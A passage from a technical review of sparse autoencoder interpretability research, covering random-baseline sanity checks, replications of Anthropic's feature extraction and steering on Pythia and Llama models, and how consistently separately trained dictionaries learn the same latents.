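The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. The cause score is how often the target fact changes, and the isolation score is how often the other facts stay the same. The RAVEL score is the average of the two.

### Where the near-ties come from

The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 latents active per token. Korznikov and colleagues give average explanation scores in their text for only two of the BatchTopK versions.

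| Version | Explained variance | Explanation score | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, full training | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.88 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| BatchTopK, Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | – | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| BatchTopK, Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | – | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
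| JumpReLU, full training | 0.852 | – | 0.704 | 0.843 | 0.722 |
| JumpReLU, Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.789 | – | 0.672 | 0.735 | 0.739 |
| JumpReLU, Frozen Decoder | 0.578 | – | 0.694 | 0.790 | 0.551 |
| JumpReLU, Frozen Encoder | 0.609 | – | 0.635 | 0.747 | 0.623 |

Korznikov and colleagues report in their abstract that the restricted versions match full training on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single version achieved all three results. The editing score comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, and the interpretability score apparently does too, although the main text gives it as 0.88. The Soft-Frozen Decoder scored only 0.66 on probing, so the 0.69 comes from the Frozen Decoder, which did badly on editing.

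The strictly frozen versions reconstruct activations much less accurately than fully trained ones. With JumpReLU, they explain 58% and 61% of the variance, compared with 85% for full training. The 58% is for the Frozen Decoder, and it depends partly on how Korznikov and colleagues chose the decoder's directions. They drew them from a distribution that matches the model's activations, which favours the directions in which those activations vary most. With directions drawn uniformly at random, the figure is 46%.

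Poor training is unlikely to explain the near-ties, even though the fully trained autoencoders saw only 500 million tokens and OpenAI used 80 times as many for its GPT-4 autoencoder. Chanin ran the same measures on an autoencoder from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, for the same layer of the same model. It scored 0.722 on probing with one latent, 0.852 with five, and 0.706 on RAVEL, about the same as the fully trained autoencoders in the table.

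### Explanation scores and probing

The explanation score and sparse probing depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Both versions with a restricted decoder still let the encoder train freely, so they are poor null models for these two measures. The latents could have learned to respond to real concepts even though the vectors they add to the reconstruction are random. That would still undermine any inference from a latent's activations that its decoder direction is meaningful, but it isn't evidence that the autoencoder has learned nothing.

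The Frozen Encoder is a better comparison, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its BatchTopK latents had explanation scores above 0.7, while the average score for full training was 0.90. On probing with one latent, it scored 0.64, compared with 0.72 for full training. Guessing gives 0.5, so the Frozen Encoder achieved a little over 60% of full training's improvement over guessing.

A random mixture of activations can produce some interpretable latents, probably because a trained language model gives similar activations to similar text. A latent that switches on only for the highest values of such a mixture may therefore respond to a group of related words. Korznikov and colleagues found latents in the restricted autoencoders for words expressing kindness, names of sports teams, and expressions about future events and deadlines. These examples came from the best-scoring latents, so they don't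 show how interpretable a typical latent is.

Korznikov and colleagues also point to the size of the dictionary to explain the probing results. With 73,728 latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and the test uses the best one for each concept. This explanation is more convincing for the Frozen Encoder than for versions with trained encoders. It also fits the results of probing with five latents, where all the restricted versions fell further behind. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that learned latents are better at combining complementary information.

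The near-tie on probing is also less precise than it looks. Chanin repeated each measure on a single autoencoder with different random seeds and calculated that two single runs of one-latent probing must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The headline gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that, so the true difference could be zero or about twice as large as the gap. A newer version of the test, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, could reliably detect a difference of 0.004.

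The Soft-Frozen Decoder and full training have similar explanation scores, 0.88 and 0.90, but their latents could still differ greatly in how specific they are, because the negative examples used in scoring are random excerpts.

### Editing and its floor

RAVEL tests the decoder, since the edited latents have to pass through it to affect the model. However, an edit that changed nothing would still average about 0.5, with a cause score of 0 and an isolation score close to 1.

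In one of Korznikov and colleagues' runs, a JumpReLU Frozen Decoder on Llama collapsed during training. It explained none of the variance, and its latents did no better than guessing on probing, but it still scored 0.485 on RAVEL. Full training scored only 0.527 on the same model. At layer 19 of Gemma, full training scored 0.51 and every restricted version scored at least 0.49. The close scores on those two layers mostly show that RAVEL barely worked there for any autoencoder.

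Layer 12 of Gemma is more informative. Full training scored 0.22 above the floor of 0.5, the Frozen Encoder 0.12 to 0.14 above it, and the Frozen Decoder about 0.05 above it. With more latents active, the Frozen Decoder got as high as 0.62, still well short of full training. Only the Soft-Frozen Decoder kept up with full training, reaching 0.78 with 320 latents active.

The revised paper's significance tests fit the same pattern. On Llama, the strictly frozen versions were significantly worse than full training at editing, though the absolute gaps were small. The Soft-Frozen Decoder was significantly worse on explained variance but not on editing or probing.

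### How random is the Soft-Frozen Decoder?

The case against sparse autoencoders therefore rests largely on the Soft-Frozen Decoder. Korznikov and colleagues treat its directions as nearly random. They calculate that the probability that any latent can point exactly at a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and conclude that the decoder must score well by combining nearly fixed random directions.

The probability is correct, but a latent may be useful without pointing exactly at a feature. A short calculation that is not in the paper gives the closest it can get. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, and the cosine between a random starting direction and a chosen feature is typically about 1/√2304, or 0.02. The two are almost at right angles. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can be written as

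d = 0.8s + 0.6u

where s is the starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it. Both have length 1, and d does too because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. To get as close as possible to the feature, the latent should point u towards it. The cosine between d and the feature is then about

0.8 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 1 ≈ 0.62

The latent starts about 89 degrees from the feature and the rule lets it turn by up to 37 degrees, so it can get within about 52 degrees of the feature. By comparison, the closest of 73,728 completely random directions would typically be about 85 degrees away, a cosine of only about 0.09.

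A cosine of 0.62 wouldn't count as recovery in the synthetic test, which requires 0.8. To reach 0.8, a latent would need a starting cosine of at least 0.28 with the feature, which practically never happens in 2,304 dimensions. The Soft-Frozen Decoder therefore can't contain accurate copies of arbitrary features. Its directions may still be good enough for editing, because they can contain a large learned component and the random remainder will overlap only slightly with any other particular feature.

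The calculation gives only the limit of what the latents could do, but the explained variance suggests that they use much of this freedom. With JumpReLU and uniformly random starting directions, the Frozen Decoder explains 46% of the variance and the Soft-Frozen Decoder 79%. The two versions differ only in whether the directions can turn, and letting them turn closes 84% of the gap between the Frozen Decoder and full training.

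Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 after watching an ordinary JumpReLU autoencoder train. After 5% of the training steps, it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most decoder directions had barely moved. After 10%, it explained 82%, and the cosines between the decoder directions and their starting directions were concentrated near 0.8. The researchers suggest that autoencoders are in a "lazy training" regime, in which a network improves greatly through small changes to its weights.

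This finding weakens the Soft-Frozen Decoder as a random baseline. If directions in an ordinary autoencoder also have cosines near 0.8 with their starting values early in training, a rule that keeps them there restricts them only mildly at that stage. The Soft-Frozen Decoder may then be closer to an autoencoder that stopped training early than to one that learned nothing.

### A narrower conclusion

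*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* now makes more moderate claims, much as Heap and colleagues moderated theirs about random networks. The February version of the abstract concluded that current sparse autoencoders "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The new abstract, on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, concludes more mildly that current measures are "insufficient to certify" that autoencoders have learned meaningful features. It also attributes the 7–9% recovery to three of the four designs instead of to sparse autoencoders in general, but it still describes the restricted versions as matching full training.

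The milder conclusion is better supported, because explained variance was high in artificial tests where autoencoders missed most of the features, and restricted versions scored respectably on measures that researchers had used as evidence of success. Korznikov and colleagues think the training objective is partly responsible, because it doesn't reward matching the features the model uses. They say they aren't judging sparse autoencoders as a paradigm, and they didn't test related methods such as transcoders, which learn to reproduce a layer's computation rather than its activations.

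The revised paper recommends that anyone proposing a new design train all three restricted versions on the same data, preferably with several seeds, and examine the gap on each measure separately. At the scale of these experiments, each autoencoder takes about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor.

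## Repeating Anthropic's feature extraction and steering on open models

Random baselines test the measures that researchers use to judge a dictionary, but they can't show whether training a sparse autoencoder on a different language model yields the kinds of latents that Anthropic described. Several people have trained sparse autoencoders on models with public weights, the largest being Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They generally found similar latents, but had more trouble trusting the labels and controlling the model.

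### Similar latents in the Pythia models

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues reached much the same result in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, using latents they extracted from two small Pythia models. Their paper came out in September 2023, a few weeks before Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*. They came from EleutherAI, Apollo Research, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. They had some contact with the companies. OpenAI gave them credits to run its models, and Hoagy Cunningham later co-wrote Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet paper. But they can't have fitted their results to Anthropic's, so the agreement is better evidence for the method than a later replication would be.

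Cunningham and colleagues trained on the residual stream, which has 512 dimensions in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger one. Like Anthropic, they used ReLU and penalised active latents. The main difference was that their encoder and decoder shared a single matrix M:

z = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀz

Each latent has one direction, which the autoencoder uses both to detect a feature and to rebuild the activations. The researchers trained on 5 to 50 million activation vectors, far less data than Anthropic used, and training took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

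They scored the latents with OpenAI's 2023 method, using GPT-4 to write the explanations and GPT-3.5 to simulate the activations. They compared 150 latents with 150 directions from each of four other sources: the residual stream's own dimensions, random directions, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the directions in which activations vary most, and ICA looks for directions that behave as independently of each other as possible.

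In early layers, the latents scored far higher than the alternatives. By layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the final layer they were barely ahead. Even the early latents had modest scores. The first five in layer 1 averaged 0.31, ranging from −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57, for a latent that responds mainly to the number 5.

These are top-and-random scores, which barely penalise explanations that are too broad, so Cunningham and colleagues scored the latents again on random excerpts alone. All the scores fell considerably, but the latents stayed ahead, especially in early layers. The residual stream's own dimensions are a weak baseline, because they were no easier to explain than random directions. Autoencoders with fewer latents than the model has dimensions also scored about as well as larger ones. The scores are therefore evidence that the method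 finds explainable directions, but little evidence about whether the model represents more features than it has dimensions.

### Swapping one name for another

The same paper includes a causal test similar to the Stanford team's swaps of neuron activations. The model has to complete sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the answer is "Bob". The researchers ran the model on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and recorded the latents' activations at one layer. They then ran the original sentence, set a chosen group of latents to their recorded activations, and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the predictions were from those for the "Vanessa" sentence. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

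The swap replaces the activations x with

x′ = x + Σ (z̄ⱼ − zⱼ) dⱼ

where the sum runs over the latents in F, zⱼ is latent j's activation on the original sentence, z̄ⱼ is its activation on the other one, and dⱼ is its decoder direction. If a few latents carry the name, a few swaps should be enough to change the answer. An existing search algorithm put the latents in order of usefulness, based on 50 examples.

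At layer 11 of Pythia-410M, swapping latents required fewer swaps and smaller changes than swapping PCA directions to get equally close to the "Vanessa" predictions. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage, which suggests that sparsity is responsible. But the sparser dictionaries could get only so close, however many latents the researchers swapped. Swapping latents doesn't change whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, which apparently included some of the information about the name.

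The remainder can be large. When the researchers replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's copy, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. This means the model went from being as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens to as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40. The causal test also covers only one task, and PCA isn't a demanding baseline. Still, like Anthropic's test of switching off the Arabic latent, this test is stronger evidence than a good explanation score.

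### Anthropic's one-layer experiment again

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, repeated Anthropic's one-layer experiment in October 2023, within weeks of its publication. He used an open one-layer model with 2,048 neurons and released his code and trained autoencoders. He reproduced the main findings. Six of the first eight ordinary latents he looked at seemed interpretable, though he stressed that he hadn't studied this rigorously. About 92% of the ordinary latents had decoder directions spread over many neurons, which supports Anthropic's view that latents don't just correspond to individual neurons.

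Nanda also found that around 60% of his latents activated on fewer than one token in 10,000, and he couldn't interpret them. Anthropic had set aside a similar group, about 7% of its latents, though it used a stricter threshold. Removing Nanda's rare latents lowered his measure of reconstruction quality only from 92% to 91%.

Nearly all of these rare latents had almost the same encoder direction. 97.5% of them had a cosine above 0.95 with the group's average direction, whereas random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. On one piece of text, 95% of them activated together. Their decoder directions had no such pattern. When Nanda trained a second autoencoder from a different seed, it had a cluster with almost the same average direction, with a cosine of 0.96 between the two averages.

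When runs with different seeds learn the same latent, researchers often take this as a sign that it reflects something in the model. Here, two runs learned the same direction, but nobody could explain it. Nanda first guessed that it must reflect some real property of the model. A commenter suggested instead that the sparsity penalty pushes useless latents to activate as rarely as possible, and that one direction may be best for this. Nanda found this fairly persuasive. It would also explain why both runs learned the same direction, because the best direction for staying inactive depends on the model's activations, not the seed.

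He tried to remove the cluster by forcing the latents away from the shared direction, but a new cluster formed along another direction. He got few rare latents on a two-layer model, but he had also switched from the layer's neuron activations to its output, so it isn't clear which change helped.

That switch is well justified because the model's 2,048 neurons feed into a residual stream of only 512 dimensions, so three-quarters of the dimensions of the neuron activations can't affect the model's output. An autoencoder trained on the neurons is still rewarded for reproducing those dimensions. Nanda also tested whether the encoder and decoder should share a matrix, as they do in Cunningham and colleagues' design. When he let their weights differ, the typical latent's encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.5.

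### How steering works

Anthropic's most famous results on Claude 3 Sonnet came from steering. For each token, it takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the text up to the layer where the autoencoder was trained. This gives the activations x.
2. Use the encoder to find zᵢ, the current activation of the chosen latent.
3. Change x along the latent's decoder direction dᵢ.
4. Run the remaining layers on the changed activations, choose the next token and repeat.

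There are two common ways to do step 3. One is to hold the latent at a fixed value v, which researchers call clamping:

x′ = x + (v − zᵢ) dᵢ

The other is to add the same amount α every time:

x′ = x + α dᵢ

The two methods are identical when the latent is off, because zᵢ is then zero. Once the model starts to write about the concept and the latent activates by itself, clamping adds less, while the other method adds as much as before.

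Templeton and colleagues called their steering results compelling evidence that their interpretations match how Claude uses its features. They derived the interpretations only from text that activates the latents, then steered on prompts where the latents were inactive. For example, a latent for transport infrastructure made Claude suggest walking across a bridge to reach the grocery store. If the label were wrong, there would be no reason to expect a bridge in the answer. The argument is sound for each latent that passes this test, but it doesn't apply to latents that nobody tested.

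### The Claude demonstrations on Llama

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated Anthropic's feature extraction and steering demonstrations on Llama 3.1 8B, then looked for cases where they failed. The three work at the Munich School of Philosophy and the California Institute of Technology. They used Llama Scope, a public set of autoencoders with one for each of the model's 32 layers and 32,768 latents in each. They took the latents' labels, written by OpenAI's o4-mini, from Neuronpedia.

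They chose a latent from layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", as their counterpart to the Golden Gate Bridge latent. It activated on an English passage about coffee and on its German and Japanese translations, but not on some specialist words, such as "portafilter" and "ristretto".

Ronge and colleagues also adapted Anthropic's specificity test. Templeton and colleagues had asked Claude 3 Opus to rate about 1,000 activations of a latent on a scale from 0, where the text is unrelated to the label, to 3, where it clearly fits. Ronge and colleagues instead wrote four sentences for each level and measured the latent's activation on them. Both the highest and the average activation rose from each level to the next. Sixteen sentences is a small sample, but this version tests whether a latent activates when its concept is present, which Anthropic found hard to check.

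Steering worked in both directions. Llama normally continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but with the coffee latent turned up, it continued with coffee. With the latent turned down, it no longer named coffee as a part of breakfast that grows mainly in Brazil, and instead described the product as "100% natural". Steering also worked with more abstract latents, such as one for regret and sadness that led Llama to continue "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with a story about going blind.

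The paper describes steering as multiplying the latent's current activation in the main text, but as adding a multiple of the latent's direction in the appendix. The appendix is probably right, because multiplying would have no effect on a latent that is off. If so, a strength of 2 in this paper means two units of activation, whereas Anthropic's "10×" means ten times the highest recorded activation, so the two scales aren't comparable.

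### Labels that don't fit

Other latents behaved in ways their labels wouldn't lead anyone to expect.

| Label | Layer | What activates it | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| References to coffee | 29 | the letters "coff", as in "coffin" | turned down: "coffin" becomes "casket" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | 18 | "exposure" in any sense, including photography | turned down: the word disappears from text about cameras |
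| The word "Morocco" and related concepts | 18 | "mor", as in "morsel" and "morals" | turned up: "Morocco" on one prompt, "morning" on another |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 18 | words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison" | turned up: water, then wine |

Ronge and colleagues argue that latents for strings of letters undermine the claim of interpretability, because the aim was to find human concepts. A less damaging reading is that o4-mini chose the wrong label. The "coff" latent has quite consistent effects. Raising it makes Llama write about coffee, and lowering it removes "coffin", so "words containing coff" would describe it well. However, Heap and colleagues found latents of this kind in networks with random weights, so even a correct label wouldn't show that the autoencoder had found anything the model learned.

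The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell what went wrong with the "exposure" latent. The latent may combine several concepts, or its label may be too narrow. In either case, steering by the label would have side effects. Someone trying to make Llama write less about chemical hazards would also change how it writes about photography.

Similar labels cause a related problem. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 latents across the 32 layers with labels mentioning coffee, including five in layer 18. Templeton and colleagues had already seen latents split into finer ones in bigger dictionaries. Their smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. If the five coffee latents came from such a split, each should specialise. To test this, Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms for each label, such as "latte art" for café culture, and measured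 all five latents on all 50 terms.

Only two of the five sets of terms activated the intended latent most strongly, when chance alone would give one. The test is weak, though, because the researchers presented the terms without surrounding text, and their own experiments show that the "drinks" latent responds to "coffee" only in phrases such as "cup of coffee". Some of the terms, such as "Espresso diplomacy" and "Caffeine capitalism", are also unlike anything that would have been common in the latents' training data. The test does show that the labels are a poor guide to which of the five latents to use.

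Ronge and colleagues also found latents whose activity seems unrelated to meaning. One labelled as concerning climate change was active on 97% of tokens. Another, labelled as concerning weight loss, activated most strongly on the marker that opens every text. Turning that latent down still changed a New Year's goal in the model's output from getting fit to reading 50 books, so its label was partly accurate.

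### Finding the right strength

The effect of steering also depends heavily on its strength. Steering with a tennis latent changed Llama's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and to tennis only at strength 2. With a latent for the health effects of coffee, the output mentioned coffee at strength 5 and tea at 6, and its sentences were broken at 8. A latent for pigeons made Llama name the American robin at every strength the researchers tried.

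Some of these changes may be due to chance. Ronge and colleagues report one 70-token continuation for each setting, sampled with some randomness. They fixed the random seed, but the paper still includes two different unsteered continuations of "My favorite drink is", which diverge after the margarita. If the model's text can change without any steering, a single switch from baseball to soccer isn't strong evidence about the tennis latent. Repeating each prompt 20 times would have settled whether the changes came from steering or chance.

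Comparing layers is more informative because the differences are large. Three latents in different layers have the same label, "references to coffee". The table shows how Llama continued "My favorite drink is" with each one turned up.

| Strength | Layer 6 | Layer 19 | Layer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | margarita, then coffee | margarita | margarita |
| 5 | mostly the word "coffee" | fluent text about coffee | margarita |
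| 10 | strings of coffee words | fluent text about coffee | fluent text about coffee |
| 20 | strings of coffee words | fluent text about coffee | fluent text about coffee |
| 30 | fragments of words | repeated "beans" and "shops" | fluent text about coffee |
| 50 | gibberish | gibberish | gibberish |

Ronge and colleagues see this as a serious problem for the labels. But each layer has its own autoencoder, so there is no reason latents with the same label should need the same strength. Louapre (2025) offers a simpler explanation in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*. He found that steering worked best when the added vector was about half as long as the layer's typical activation vector. Activations tend to get larger in later layers because each layer adds to the running total. A strength of 5 is therefore a much bigger disturbance in layer 6 than in layer 29, which fits the order in the table.

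Louapre, who works at the AI company Hugging Face, tried to reproduce "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude obsessed with the bridge that Anthropic put online for a day in May 2024. He used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and a latent from layer 15 that clearly responds to the Eiffel Tower. At a steering strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. But when he asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect and 11 produced a clear mention of the tower. No single strength suited both prompts, so the best value depends on the prompt as well as the layer.

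Louapre couldn't reproduce Anthropic's settings. The latent's highest recorded activation was 4.77, so steering at five to ten times the maximum, as Anthropic did, would mean strengths of about 24 to 48. Anything above 20 almost always produced gibberish. He doesn't know why Claude could be steered so much more strongly. It may be because Claude is larger or because Anthropic's autoencoder was better.

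Louapre then scored the steered answers for fluency, relevance to the question and mentions of the tower, using one set of 400 prompts to tune the method and another 400 to test it. Clamping produced more mentions of the tower than adding a constant, without making the text less fluent. This is consistent with the idea that adding a constant steers too strongly when the model is already writing about the tower. Steering several Eiffel Tower latents at once helped very little, and a plain instruction in the prompt worked better than any kind of steering.

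### Anthropic's own test of steering

Anthropic had reported similar problems in *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024), more than a year before Ronge and colleagues. The paper covers 29 latents from the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, all related to social bias or politics. The researchers varied the strength of each one from −20 to 20 and gave the model multiple-choice tests of knowledge and bias. The model kept most of its general knowledge between −5 and 5, but its accuracy fell sharply outside that range. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that steering also lowered factual recall and reasoning scores for Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft.

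Within the safe range, some latents had the effects their labels suggest. Turning up one for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. Two latents for neutrality and balance reduced bias scores in all nine categories of the test. Others had effects their labels did not suggest. A latent for awareness of gender bias increased gender bias in the model's answers by 10% and age bias by 13%. The anti-abortion latent raised anti-immigration answers by about 22%, while a latent about immigration raised them by only 4%.

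The model may have learned to associate the two opinions because they often go together in political writing, so the last result doesn't necessarily mean that the anti-abortion latent is faulty. Anthropic suggests a similar explanation. The cause makes little difference to anyone who wants to change one opinion without changing the other. Anthropic concluded that the contexts where a latent activates don't reliably predict the effects of steering it, and that steering "may not yet be a reliable way" to make targeted changes. This conclusion is much more cautious than what Templeton and colleagues wrote five months earlier.

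Ronge and colleagues object that a test of general knowledge can't show that steering works, because a latent with no influence would leave the model's knowledge intact and appear to have a wide safe range. The objection is right about the knowledge tests, but Anthropic also ran the bias and political tests over the same range and found large effects. The objection would apply to any of the 29 latents that changed neither the bias results nor the political ones.

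### How far the Llama results apply to Claude

Ronge and colleagues couldn't examine Claude, so they had to assume that models with similar designs, data and tasks learn similar features. If that assumption is wrong, neither their successes nor their failures provide much evidence about Anthropic's dictionary.

The Llama autoencoders were far smaller than Anthropic's largest, which had about 12 million working latents, more than 300 times as many as each of them. Templeton and colleagues found that an autoencoder had roughly an even chance of containing a latent for a particular city, animal, food or chemical element if the word's frequency was about one divided by the number of working latents. If the same rule holds for Llama, an autoencoder with 32,768 latents would tend to have separate latents only for things that come up at least once in about 33,000 words. Rarer things would have to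 share latents, which could be why one is labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics". Some of the odd latents might therefore disappear in a larger autoencoder, although Anthropic found unpredictable steering effects when it evaluated its own largest one.

The paper's examples are also hand-picked, as Ronge and colleagues acknowledge. They make the same complaint about Anthropic, whose best-known latents were among its clearest. Neither set of examples shows what share of latents behave as labelled. Ronge and colleagues reply that a method for safety-critical use should not have failures that are so easy to find. That standard is reasonable for a safety guarantee, which Anthropic had not claimed to offer.

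Ronge and colleagues recommend that researchers focus less on what a latent represents and more on whether they can predict the effects of changing it. They compare this to medicine, where regulators approve drugs based on trials without knowing everything about how the drugs work. This is sensible advice for steering, but it is less helpful for people who hope to catch a deceptive model by watching its latents, because they would rely on the latents' labels.

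## Whether separately trained dictionaries contain the same features

If a latent reflects something in the language model, a second autoencoder trained on the same model from a different random start should learn it too. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues made the related argument that finding the same features in different models could be significant evidence that the features are "real", or at least reproducible, rather than artifacts of dictionary learning.

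In Bricken and colleagues' comparison of two one-layer models, half of the latents had a correlation below 0.72 with their closest match. The researchers suggested that the dictionaries might have divided the same concepts differently, or that the two language models might have learned different features. Later researchers mostly compared dictionaries trained on the same model, which rules out the second explanation.

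### How researchers match latents

The latents in a dictionary have no natural order, so latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 3,000 in another. If both autoencoders come from the same layer of the same model, one can compare their decoder directions by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(d, d′) = d · d′ / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖)

Bricken and colleagues couldn't use this measure because two models may store the same feature in different directions, so they compared the latents' activations on the same text.

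The simplest way to match latents is to pair each one with the most similar latent in the other dictionary, but several latents can then share the same match. Suppose one dictionary has a latent for each day of the week, while the other has a single latent for all the days. The seven latents might all match the single one, which would exaggerate the agreement. To avoid this, researchers can give every latent a different partner and choose the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing efficiently.

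The choice makes little difference in practice. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same matches either way. Latents with similar directions also tend to behave similarly. Among latents that recurred in every run, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the activations of matched latents, compared with a median of at most 0.03 between a latent and its second-best match.

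### Same data, different seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) of EleutherAI trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on Pythia-160M. The training runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the seed. Paulo and Belrose paired latents across the two autoencoders, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this measure, only 42% of the latents were shared, and the figure fell to 30% on Llama 3 8B with 131,072 latents.

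The cosines fell into a high group and a low group, so these figures don't depend heavily on the exact threshold. Paulo and Belrose call latents without a close partner "orphans". Orphans had lower detection scores on average, but some had excellent explanations, so a single training run can miss features that are easy to describe. One orphan responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responds to fragments of longer words.

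Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between separately trained dictionaries fell when they added latents or allowed more of them to be active, and rose with longer training. It was also higher for autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty, such as Anthropic's ReLU design, than for TopK autoencoders.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured these effects more precisely. In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappears in other runs. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The table compares designs with 16,384 latents.

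| Design | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |

Autoencoders that reconstructed better were often less stable. The ReLU autoencoders were by far the most stable, but they explained less of the variance than TopK autoencoders with a similar number of active latents. Lim and colleagues found a larger effect of k on Pythia-70M. Across three seeds, 64% of latents recurred in every run at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3% at k = 256. Most latents at k = 256 were almost never active, but only about 16% of the rest recurred.

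These results suggest that the conditions of Anthropic's one-layer experiment favoured overlap, because it used a ReLU autoencoder with only 4,096 latents. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has more than 8,000 times as many. OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary uses TopK and has 16 million latents, and both choices tend to reduce overlap. Outsiders can't measure the overlap on either model, and extrapolating from Pythia to GPT-4 would be risky.

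### Why another team reported 0.80

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely report how consistent their dictionaries are, and that high consistency is achievable. For TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M, they report a score of 0.80. This seems to contradict the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on the same model, but the two numbers measure different things. Song and colleagues' score is the average cosine over all pairs in the best one-to-one pairing:

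score = (1/n) Σ |cos(dᵢ, d′ₘ₍ᵢ₎)|

where n is the number of latents and m(i) is the partner of latent i. If 75% of the pairs had a cosine of 0.97 and the rest had 0.29, the score would be 0.80, even though a quarter of the latents had no real match. In Song and colleagues' own results, 2,743 of 16,383 pairs (17%) had cosines below 0.58. The score also ignores the encoder directions, which Paulo and Belrose required to match as well.

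The experiments differ too. Song and colleagues used half as many latents and a different part of the network. For each design, they tried several settings and kept the one with the highest consistency across three runs. This is a fair way to show what is achievable, but it means 0.80 is a best case rather than a typical result. The amount of training data can't explain the gap, because Paulo and Belrose used 16 times as much.

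Researchers also disagree about which design is most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK most consistent, whereas both Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues found ReLU more stable than TopK. Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries contained many rarely active latents, which contributed little to the score and lowered the average. The ranking therefore probably depends on how well the training procedure avoids such latents.

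Within the TopK dictionaries, the average cosine between paired latents also rose with frequency, from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequently active ones. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of paired latents' explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3 and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7, so a high cosine usually means that both runs found latents with similar descriptions.

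### How much training data it takes

The rarest latents may match poorly because the autoencoder has seen too few examples of them. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues tested how agreement changes with the amount of training data. They compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference of the same design trained on 500 million. The table shows their results for Gemma 2 2B. "Same partner" means that encoder and decoder matching chose the same latent in the reference, and "shared" means that both cosines were also above 0.7.

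| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

By 25 to 50 million tokens, reconstruction quality was generally very close to that of the reference. Two autoencoders can therefore do their training task about equally well even when most of the latents in one have no close match in the other.

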